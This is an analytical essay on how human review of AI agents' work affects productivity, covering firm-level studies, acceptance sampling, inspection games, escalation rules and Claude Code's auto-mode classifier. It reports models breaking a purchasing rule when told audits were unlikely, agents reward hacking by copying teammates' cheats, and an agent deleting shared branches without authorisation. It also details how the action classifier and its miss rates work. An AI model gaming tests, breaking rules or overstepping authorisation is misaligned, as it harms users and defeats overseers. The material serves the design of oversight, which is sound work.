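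Developers may adopt a tool just as they enter a busy period, which would make the tool look better than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked this by running the same comparison on two tools that don't use AI. They found no lasting effect on commits from a paid GitHub subscription and a 23% increase from Docker, a tool for packaging software. Busy periods could account for some of the rise in commits from agents, but probably not most of it.

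A bigger reason for caution is that the estimates average each developer's percentage change. If one person goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more commits. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, who made about 21 commits a week. Firms that employ full-time programmers should probably expect a gain closer to 62%.

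The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of output. A team that publishes on the first of every month could put twice as much into each release and show no increase in releases. The results also vary by product. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and for Codex were 1% and 0.2%, too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Code may be a better tool, or the people who chose it may have been better placed to benefit.

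Even so, the drop from code to releases is too large to dismiss, and it resembles what Amdahl's law predicts. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), calculates that each generation of tools behaved as if it sped up only 32% to 36% of the work, which would limit the total speedup to about 1.5 times.

That limit may change. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the maximum gain the fitted model predicts from unlimited code alone. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help with later steps, for example by summarising a change for its reviewer. They expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of those steps.

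Some of the loss happens after release, when no reviewer is involved. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps didn't collect more ratings in total in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have time for more of them. If time is the limit, a developer who dropped every check would publish more apps but gain hardly any users.

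### Slower reviews inside firms

Demirer and colleagues count what developers produce but don't measure how long anyone spends reviewing it. Chen and Stratton (2026) measure review time in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records include code, reviews, calendars, and the task lists teams keep in Jira. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because legal and security checks took longer at some firms. Chen and Stratton compare firms that had adopted AI with firms that hadn't yet, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

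The August 2026 version of the paper covers 718 firms up to March 2026. It found that agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by the number of Jira tasks teams completed, rose slightly but not significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Bigger tasks would hide a real gain, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no sign that tasks had become bigger.

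Reviews took longer, drew more comments, and more often ended with the reviewer asking for changes. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of that version, adds that the pull requests had not grown. If that is right, larger pull requests don't explain the longer reviews. The drafts may have been worse, or the reviewers may have been stricter.

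Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November, with data up to August 2026 from 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the new estimates as 44% more lines of code, 35.7% more pull requests and 13.7% more finished tasks, though the last is only borderline statistically significant. The August version found no measurable gain in output, but the new estimates suggest there may be a modest one, and the 13.7% lies just outside the August version's range of possible values. The newer data include five more months of improving agents, but the set of firms also changed, so it isn't clear which of the two moved the estimate.

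In the November figures, pull requests took 56.1% longer to get approval. The wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, and the review itself by 58.5%. If reviewers had already been almost fully booked, a third more pull requests would have multiplied the wait. An increase of 60% looks more like changes sitting untouched until someone gets round to them. One engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed had a single senior colleague who could approve changes and who looked at them about once a week, according to Pipeline Mag. A firm could cut that delay a great deal by having the colleague look every day, without reviewing any less carefully.

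Hiring more reviewers is difficult because in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code, which a new hire would first have to learn. Firms instead moved existing staff from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, while the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams respond to the extra code by approving it unread, but he took that back after seeing these results. He cautions, however, that firms which pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports don't measure how often software fails in use.

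The revised paper ends with a simulation of the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%. A firm with slow review would then have 36% of the output of a firm with fast review, and 17% of that firm's gain over today.

Those numbers give firms a financial reason to want faster review, but they are not an estimate of the gain from abandoning it. Better tests and smaller changes could also speed up review. The danger, according to Woodruff, is that automatic approval would shorten the time to approval just as well.

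### How much of the gap is oversight

None of these comparisons includes a firm that used AI without reviewing its code. The firms reviewed code before they had AI and kept reviewing it afterwards, so the estimates measure what AI adds when review stays in place. To work out how much oversight reduces the gain, we have to guess what the same firms would have produced with AI but without review.

The crudest estimate assumes that every extra pull request was good and that only review kept it from becoming finished work. On the November figures, a firm that used to complete 100 units of work would complete 135.7 without review and 113.7 with it. Its relative speed would be 84%, but it would retain only 38% of the gain in output. This reverses the pattern of the earlier 100-hour task, where the retained share of hours saved was high but relative speed could be very low. AI has so far added only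 about a third to these firms' pull requests, so losing 22 units removes most of the gain but leaves output not far below what it would be without review.

Suppose half of those 22 units were bad drafts that no sensible firm would ship. Relative speed would then rise to 91% and the retained share to 55%. The figure of one half is made up, and neither study provides a better one.

Much of the gap probably has nothing to do with sign-off. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* lists product decisions, design reviews, quality testing, compliance, infrastructure and release processes among the steps that held up shipping before agents arrived. Some of these are checks, which a firm that delegates everything could drop. But someone still has to decide what to build. Even StrongDM's team writes specifications, which takes time however fast the agents are.

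Time spent repairing poor drafts is harder to classify. When a reviewer sends a change back, the time until the agent or its user fixes it counts as part of the review. Under full delegation, a serious fault would reach customers and the firm would have to repair it later, possibly in a hurry. If the requested change was only a matter of taste, the firm would save the time altogether.

Some firms have also made their review stricter. In one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer said their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code after AI-written changes caused outages. Woodruff rightly treats this as a single anecdote. But if many firms did the same, part of the increase in review time comes from a decision to check more, which the firms could reverse.

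The crude guess could also understate how much review reduces output. Engineers who no longer had to read one another's changes could spend those hours running more agents, so a full delegator might produce far more than 135.7 units. How much more would depend on whether there was more work worth doing.

Many firms are already testing a middle course, in which AI does the reviewing. In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. Jellyfish compared 18 of its own developers who used an AI reviewer called Bugbot with 54 who didn't, over 53 days in early 2026. Users submitted 38.2 pull requests each and non-users 18.4, which the company presents as a doubling of throughput. But users' pull requests averaged 268 lines and non-users' 1,481, which works out to about 10,000 lines per user and 27,000 per non-user. The users may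 mostly have cut their work into smaller pieces, which are easier to review but don't amount to a doubling of output. Jellyfish acknowledges that the two groups may have differed from the start.

### The pace of the organisation

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that even at Google DeepMind, where AI wrote most of the production code, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) quoted him as calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

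The 88% covers changes that engineers steered or contributed to, so it is not the share that waited for approval. Steering could mean a one-line correction while the agent worked, and contributing could mean writing the hardest part by hand. If an agent has misunderstood the task, removing the engineer who corrects it would save a little time but produce the wrong change. The figure therefore suggests that DeepMind's agents still needed help with most changes, which limits what full delegation could have gained there in 2026.

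In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on those abilities. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. Software development involves both kinds of task, since a test can check whether a program sorts a list correctly but not whether customers wanted the list.

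If they are right, a firm that drops its sign-offs gains less than it hopes, because it still has to reorganise everything around those sign-offs. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes the same disappointment in firms that hand out AI tools and hear of impressive gains in a few places, but barely speed up as a whole.

This is less comfort to a restrained firm than it seems, because rules about who must approve what are part of how a company is organised. Slow organisational change and human oversight are therefore partly the same obstacle. A new company has fewer old procedures to undo and can build its work around agents from the first day, as StrongDM's team did. An established rival that keeps both its reviewers and its old habits may struggle to tell which is slowing it down.

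Much of that loss may be avoidable. Only 14% of respondents to LeadDev's survey said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. In the other organisations, a spelling correction on a help page may well wait for review by the same senior engineer as a change to the payment system.

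## Checking a random sample of the work

A firm that stops reviewing every change can still review some of them, and manufacturers developed a method, called acceptance sampling, for deciding how many to check. Engineers in the Bell telephone system developed the first version in 1924. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, presented it as a way to protect the buyer from bad batches at the lowest inspection cost. The Second World War greatly increased its use, because armies needed some assurance about the quality of their supplies. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) describes how the wartime plans developed into a military standard.

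*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) gives the basic procedure. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch and counts the defective items. If the count is within a preset limit, the firm accepts the whole batch. Otherwise, inspectors check every remaining item and repair or replace the defective ones. For AI agents, a batch could be a week of resolved IT tickets. Engineers would reopen the rest of the tickets only if the sample contained too many that were badly resolved.

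### How many items to check

Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are bad. A randomly chosen action is good with probability 0.99, so n of them are all good with probability 0.99^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad action, a reviewer needs 0.99^n to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

or 299 checks. This assumes, as Dodge and Romig do, that the inspector never overlooks a defect. If p is the fraction of bad actions and d is the catch rate, each check finds a bad action with probability p × d, and the formula becomes

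n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × d)

A reviewer who notices only half the errors needs 598 checks. A good shortcut is to divide three by p × d.

Batch size has little effect on the answer, because each draw has about a 1% chance of picking a bad item whether the batch holds ten thousand items or a million.

| Items in the batch, 1% of them bad | Checks needed | Share of the work checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 26% |
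| 10,000 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 298 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 0.03% |

The number of checks also rises only slightly with batch size in Dodge and Romig's tables, which allow a 10% chance of missing a bad batch instead of 5%. A batch of 1,000 needs 205 checks, and a batch of 10,000 needs 230. At two minutes each, 299 checks take about ten hours, and that number is still enough if the firm's output grows a hundredfold. Liang's model assumed that people inspect a fixed share of the output, but a firm that samples this way inspects a smaller share as its output grows.

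Sampling preserves more of the gain from automation than the other two forms of selective oversight, mainly because the work doesn't wait for it. The other two stop some cases until a person answers, and the number of those cases normally rises with volume. In the earlier example, a half-hour sign-off on a six-minute task reduced relative speed to 17%. If a person instead spends half an hour checking each of 298 tasks out of 100,000 finished ones, relative speed returns to 100%, and the human time averages about five seconds per task across all 100,000.

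Failed batches take the most work, and a strict rule fails many good ones. If only 0.1% of actions are bad and the firm reopens a batch whenever it finds even one error in 299 checks, it will reopen about a quarter of its batches. Dodge and Romig found that checking a larger sample but allowing more errors can reduce the total work. In their example, a batch of 1,000 is unacceptable if 3% of it is defective, but normal production is only 0.45% defective. Inspectors who check 75 items and allow no defects have to inspect 29% of normal batches in full, for an average of 340 items per batch. Checking 170 items and allowing two defects gives the same protection, but only 4% of normal batches fail and the average falls to 205.

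Many real samples are much smaller than this. The restrained firm that reads twenty merged changes a week has an 82% chance of finding nothing in any given week, even if 1% of its changes are bad. It would need 15 weeks to read 299 changes, and by then it might be using a different agent. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that a model's supplier can update it quietly, so a system that passes its tests today may fail them tomorrow even though nobody has changed the code. Dodge and Romig had a similar worry about factories, and advised against combining items made under different conditions in one batch. For agents, this means starting a new batch whenever the model or its instructions change, which is hard if the supplier doesn't announce the change.

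### Sampling as a deterrent

Random checks can also improve the work that nobody checks, if the people doing it know that an inspector might look. Game theorists study this with the inspection game. In the version that Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, describe, a violator gains g and pays a penalty p if an inspector checks. When the inspector checks with probability y, the violator can expect

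g − y × p

so the violation pays unless y × p exceeds g. If a contractor saves $1,000 by skimping on a job and loses $10,000 when caught, the client has to check more than 10% of jobs. If the client's checks detect only half of the skimping, that rises to 20%.

The inspector has incentives too. A check costs k and earns a reward r if it uncovers a violation, so checking is worthwhile only if the violation rate is above k/r. If everyone follows the rule, the inspector has no reason to keep checking, and once the checks stop, breaking the rule becomes worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, violations occur at a rate of k/r and checks at a rate of g/p, where g is the gain from a violation and p is the penalty. Doubling the penalty therefore halves the rate of checks but doesn't change how often people break the rule.

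Ishikawa and Fontanari get a more intuitive result in simulations of limited populations whose members copy more successful peers, where high penalties do suppress violations. A simpler solution is for the firm to fix its checking rate in advance and stick to it, which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call leadership in *Inspection games* (2002). In *Recursive inspection games* (2016), von Stengel finds that when an inspector commits to a random schedule with a limited number of inspections, the other side obeys the rule as long as any inspections remain. In practice, the firm would have to keep reading its weekly sample even after a year of clean results, when doing so feels like a waste of time.

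*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports one of the best field tests, in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Some villages, chosen at random, were told that government auditors would definitely examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers later dug samples out of the roads to estimate what each had really cost. Missing spending averaged 27.7 percentage points in villages with the usual risk and 19.2 in those expecting an audit. The reduction was about as large where auditors came only after construction had finished, so it seems to have come from the threat of an audit rather than from corrections that the auditors ordered.

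A good deal of money still went missing when villages were certain to be audited. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly faulty paperwork, which would rarely support a prosecution. Even so, each audit cost about $335 and reduced the amount lost by about $468. Olken suspects that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit for less money.

Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, tested a rate in that range in Brazil. They worked with the federal audit agency to raise the yearly chance of an audit from about 5% to 25% in 120 randomly chosen municipalities. The share of public purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points, from 32%. Local health services did not improve, although about half of households reported fewer visits from health workers than the rules required. Consistent with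 the inspection game, they argue that officials who rig purchases leave documents and can go to prison, while health workers who skip visits risk at most their jobs, and auditors can rarely prove what happened.

### What an audit means to an AI agent

The same logic applies to the people and companies that deploy agents, since they have money and reputations to lose. It may also apply even when no one is cheating. Dodge and Romig reported that the cost of inspecting failed batches in full pushed manufacturers to find and fix the cause of the drop in quality. A team that has to reopen a week of tickets after a failed sample has the same reason to fix its agent.

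It is much less clear whether the threat of an audit changes what the agent does. An agent has no salary to lose, and its owner pays any fine. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. The law required environmentally certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. Ten models obeyed the requirement every time when told only about it. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance stayed at 100% for five models but fell to 48% for Gemma 4 31B and 34% for Gemini 3 Flash.

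Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where a fine for collecting children late made more parents late because they treated it as a price. In the inspection game, a fine too small to deter has no effect, but some of these models behaved worse when told about such a fine than when enforcement wasn't mentioned. Anyone who wants to deter an agent by telling it about audits should first test how that model reacts.

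Agents can respond to audits as the theory predicts when they are told what each choice would earn. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between truthful and misleading reports. When the chance of an audit didn't depend on the report's contents and the models could see what each choice would earn, they overwhelmingly chose the truth. They did so much less often when they had to work out the best choice from a description of the audit policy. In a separate simulation of ideal decision-makers, 98.4% of reports were truthful when every report had at least a 10% chance of an audit. This is a reason to choose the sample at random, whatever the agent reports about its own work.

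For now, a firm should probably sample its agents' work mainly to find faults it can fix, and treat any deterrent effect on the agents as a bonus. Faults are easier to correct in software than among village officials, because a team that finds a bad instruction can fix it in every copy of the agent at once.

### Rare disasters and late discoveries

Sampling is good at showing how common errors are, but some errors matter even if they are extremely rare. Suppose one action in 100,000 destroys a customer's records. A sample of 299 has a 0.3% chance of including such an action, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 checks. A firm whose agents take a million actions a year would expect ten such losses, and its samples would almost certainly miss them all. Dodge and Romig themselves noted that sampling may be unsuitable for vital features if inspectors can check every item.

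The small size of the sample also depends on the firm caring about the rate of errors rather than their number. A 1% error rate means ten bad actions in a thousand, but ten thousand in a million. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten bad actions in a batch, the firm has to check about 26% of the batch, however large it is. If there is only one bad action, the firm has to check 95% of the batch to have the same chance of finding it.

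Checking afterwards also means that errors do their damage before anyone looks. Dodge and Romig's inspectors could still repair a failed batch, but a firm that samples finished work has already let the agent act. If it checks a fraction f of the work and its reviewers have a catch rate of d, each bad action has a probability f × d of coming to light. On average, the number of bad actions up to and including the first one caught is therefore

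1 / (f × d)

Checking a smaller share of the work takes less human work but lets more errors through before the first is found. A firm that checks 2% of refunds with perfect reviewers will make 50 bad refunds, on average, before it notices a fault. If the reviewers miss half the errors, it will make 100. If the firm checks only 0.03%, which is enough for a batch of a million, it will make over 3,000 even with perfect reviewers.

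Checking a sample afterward may be fine for five-dollar refunds or the reversible IT tickets at Dayos, but the check has to come before any action that could cause irreversible harm.

### Errors that cluster

The estimate of 299 checks also assumes that each check provides new information, which may not be true when agents read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether reward hacking spreads among them. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade working around the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

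Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. When Vaid added a line to the team's record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the agent responsible had been penalised, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

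Vaid then built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and none of that work was labelled as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work, where an honest agent can usually pass the tests. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, in the first fourteen. Results varied among other models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the experiments show that errors can be much more concentrated in some groups of agents than in others.

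Clustering does no harm if the reviewer draws 299 separate items at random from the whole batch, because 1% of the items are bad however they are arranged. But reviewers have a good reason to take several items from the same team of agents. Once they understand one project, the next item from it is quicker to check. If the items within a team resemble one another, those extra checks add less information than they appear to:

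effective sample = checks / (1 + (checks per team − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if items from the same team are no more alike than items from different teams, and 1 if each team's items are either all good or all bad. Suppose a reviewer makes 300 checks by reading twenty items from each of fifteen teams.

| Correlation within a team | Effective sample |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 103 |
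| 0.4 | 35 |
| 1 | 15 |

With a correlation of 0.4, the 300 checks measure the error rate about as precisely as 35 independent ones. In the extreme case, where 1% of a large number of teams cheat on everything and the others never cheat, the reviewer has an 86% chance of finding no cheating. Reading one item from each of 300 teams would reduce that chance to 5%, but the reviewer would then have to understand 300 projects.

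Distributing the checks across teams doesn't help with errors that spread over time. In Vaid's networks, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. A sample from the first of those rounds would have greatly underestimated the cheating in the last. Where agents share their work, frequent small samples are therefore safer than one large sample a month, even if the total number of checks is the same.

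Clustering also helps a reviewer who has found one bad item decide where to look next. In those networks, checking an agent with a cheating neighbour would have uncovered a cheat 44% of the time, against 2% for any other agent. A firm that records which agents read which work could find a first case with a small random sample, then check the agents that had read that work.

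## Sending only doubtful cases to a person

Exception-only escalation sends suspicious actions to a reviewer before they do any damage, whereas random sampling is as likely to pick a harmless-looking action as a suspicious one. How much speed a firm loses depends on the share of tasks escalated. In the earlier example, a half-hour sign-off on every six-minute task cut relative speed to 17%. If only 30% of tasks need a sign-off, relative speed is 40%. At 5% it is 80%, and at 0.5% it is 98%.

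### When a review is worth its price

A firm should send an action to a person when

chance of error × catch rate × loss avoided > cost of review

The cost of review includes the reviewer's paid time and whatever the firm loses by waiting. Suppose an agent is about to make a payment that has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A wrong payment loses $10,000, reviewers stop half of the wrong ones, and a review costs $4. The expected benefit is 0.001 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $5, so the review is worth it, though only by a dollar. Rearranging the rule gives the lowest chance of error that justifies a review:

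$4 / (0.5 × $10,000) = 0.08%

Small changes reverse the decision. If reviewers catch 35% of wrong payments instead of half, the benefit falls to $3.50. If each payment loses another $1.50 while it waits, the cost rises to $5.50. Refusing good payments also adds to the cost, by an average of about $2 per review if the reviewer refuses one good payment in a hundred and each refusal causes $200 of trouble.

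Even when the rule favours review, a manager may conclude that the checks are useless after a month in which reviewers stopped nothing. On these numbers, reviewers approve about 2,000 payments for every wrong one they stop, spending $8,000 to save $10,000.

The manager may also be right, because the 0.1% error rate is hard to verify. Even if its reviewers never miss an error, a firm would have to check about 3,000 random payments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong payment at that rate. The review would be a waste of money if the rate were 0.05%, but telling the two rates apart takes many thousands more checks.

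### Rejecting a case and deferring it

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. Chow's machine could decline to answer, which researchers now call the reject option. If a wrong answer causes a loss of L and a rejection causes a loss of c, the machine should reject any case whose chance of error is above c/L. The rule for payments adds a catch rate, because the person who receives a rejected case may also get it wrong.

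*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) relates Chow's rule to later research on learning to defer, in which a model either answers or passes the case to another decision-maker. Whether it should defer then depends on how much better the other decision-maker would do, as well as on the model's own chance of error.

Suppose an error costs a hospital $1,000 and a radiologist's review costs $20. On a blurred scan, the AI has a 10% chance of error and the radiologist has a 9% chance, so a review avoids only $10 of expected loss. On a sharper scan with an unusual feature, the AI has a 3% chance of error and the radiologist has a 0.1% chance, so a review avoids $29. The hospital should send the radiologist only the sharper scan, even though the AI is more likely to be wrong about the blurred one.

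To decide how many cases to send to people, a firm can rank its cases from most to least doubtful and plot the overall error rate against the share that people decide. The curve starts at the AI's error rate, when people review nothing, and ends at the reviewers' error rate, when they decide every case. If the ranking is good, the curve falls steeply and then flattens.

If reviewers are perfect, the slope at any point is the chance of error in the next case. Suppose the next 1% of cases in line each have a 20% chance of error. Escalating them removes errors from 0.2% of all cases. Further along, where the next 1% have only a 2% chance of error, the same amount of human work removes a tenth as many errors. The firm should stop escalating when this chance falls to the threshold from the escalation rule. If the ranking is worthless, the curve is a straight line, and the firm might as well choose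 cases at random.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, measured this trade-off for 16 AI agents on 750 hospital cases. The agents answered audit questions, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and gave a confidence level with each verdict. The researchers' evaluation framework, READY, accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the others to a clinician. They set each agent's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent passed if the results showed with 95% statistical confidence that the agent and its reviewers together were right at least 76% of the time.

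Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person to pass, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better. Among the half of cases each agent was most confident about, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for GPT-5.4.

Compared with escalating cases at random, using the agents' confidence scores saved people from reviewing an estimated 19% or so of all cases with Sonnet 5, and about 9% with GPT-5.4. When Chatrath and colleagues set the thresholds, they aimed for 81%, five points above the target, to allow for bad luck in the second half. They also assumed that clinicians get 90% of escalated cases right. Under that assumption, an agent that escalated cases at random would have had to escalate nearly half of them to reach 81%.

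An agent's accuracy was barely related to how well it ranked its own answers. Gemini-3.1-Pro was right in 70.9% of cases but used only five different confidence values, and it could pass only by sending every case to a person. The review rate at a single target can also be a misleading measure of ranking. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its answers better, but it needed almost twice as much review. None of its available thresholds came close to the target, so it had to use a much stricter one than necessary.

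The study's main weakness is that no clinician reviewed the escalated cases. The 90% accuracy for reviewers is an assumption, and probably a generous one, since the cases an agent is unsure about may also be hard for people. Sonnet 5 would still have passed with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 needed reviewers who were right 81% of the time. The assumption also explains why every agent had to escalate more than 90% of its cases to meet a target of 85%. With the five-point margin, the agent and its reviewers together had to reach 90%, the same accuracy assumed for the reviewers alone.

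### How auto mode decides what to block

READY relies on the agent's self-reports, whereas Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate model to evaluate the agent's actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan started in auto mode.

Anthropic divides the agent's actions into three tiers:

| Actions | Examples | What happens |
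|---|---|---|
| Those that can't change anything, or that the user has already allowed | Reading a file, searching the code | They run at once |
| Edits inside the project folder | Rewriting a source file | They run at once, and the user can inspect them later through version control |
| Everything else | Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project | A classifier decides |

When auto mode starts, it suspends the user's broadest standing permissions, such as one that lets any Python script run. Otherwise, the most dangerous commands could skip the classifier.

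The classifier has two stages: a fast filter that gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block if in doubt, and a slower stage that reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage rarely runs.

Both stages see the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removed the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. As a result, the classifier lacks some of the context it needs. For example, if the agent wants to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

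The classifier has to determine whether the user authorised the action, which is harder than determining whether it is dangerous. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in the code, and the agent tried to delete them from the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised.

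The agent receives the reason for each block, and three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, still bring in a person. If the agent is running in an automated script with nobody to ask, the process ends.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose the classifier judges 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. Anthropic's test results, in which the full classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones, would then mean:

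| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked, of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Blocks that stop something dangerous | 1 in 92 | 1 in 6 |

The second stage prevents about 809 needless blocks and lets through one more dangerous action. If that action costs $10,000, this is worthwhile only if a needless block costs more than about $13. A retry by the agent probably costs much less than that, so the second stage is useful mainly because a person has to take over less often. A session would reach its limit of twenty blocks, when a person has to take over, after about 230 actions with the filter alone and after more than 4,000 with both stages.

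Because the test included only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%, so the classifier might allow anywhere from one to three of the ten dangerous actions. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier after work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and reported in August that the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were deliberately malicious, so the improvement may not carry over to an agent that goes too far in trying to finish its task.

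For payments, suppose each dangerous action costs $10,000, each review costs $4, and reviewers stop half of the dangerous actions they see. Reviewing all 10,000 actions would cost $40,000 and avoid $50,000 of losses, a net gain of $10,000. Reviewing only the 48 that the classifier flags would cost about $200 and avoid $41,500 of losses. Each of the remaining 9,952 actions has about a 0.017% chance of being dangerous, far below the 0.08% that would justify a review.

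But the firm would do better still to leave the blocks in place without asking anyone, which would stop all 8.3 dangerous actions and avoid $83,000 in losses. A reviewer who recognises only half of those actions would release about four, so adding human approval after a good automatic block can make the system less safe. The reviewer would also release 40 harmless actions, but this makes the review worthwhile only if each needless refusal costs the firm more than about $1,000. A person who knows that one flagged action in six is dangerous would probably be more alert than one who sees ten dangerous actions in 10,000, so the true catch rate could be higher than half.

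### More pull requests and fewer harmful sessions

Anthropic's figure of about 25% more pull requests could be entirely due to which developers chose auto mode. If those who switched were already submitting ten a week while their colleagues submitted eight, the gap would be 25% even if auto mode had no effect. Developers with long, repetitive tasks have the most reason to switch, and those tasks may produce more pull requests under any settings. The comparison group also included some users who had turned off approval prompts altogether.

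Anthropic's rollout of auto mode allows a better test. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, but stayed optional for Enterprise customers. Researchers could compare each developer's output before and after that date and see whether it rose more on the Team plan than on the Enterprise plan. This would control for lasting differences between developers, although those who had chosen their own default could still ignore the change. Randomly assigning people to the two modes would be better still.

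Anthropic also compared how often the two modes led to serious harm. It used sessions flagged by its safety system in May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. It looked for harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. These appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

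These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall. If the safety system flagged 1,000 of a million manual sessions and 3,000 of a million auto-mode sessions, the same percentages would give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto-mode sessions. Auto mode would then have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage.

People also choose their mode to suit the work. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If they do, manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes do serious damage, and will look worse even if the reviewers are doing well. Anthropic's controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids this problem because the people and the classifier judged the same commands. Auto mode did better in that experiment too.

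### One radiologist instead of two

The evidence on breast screening, unlike that on coding agents, includes a large randomised trial. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to one in which AI determined how many radiologists would read the images.

The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The readers could see the score. For the riskier examinations, they could also switch on marks that highlighted suspicious areas, after first looking at the images without them. A radiologist always made the final decision on whether to call a woman back for more tests.

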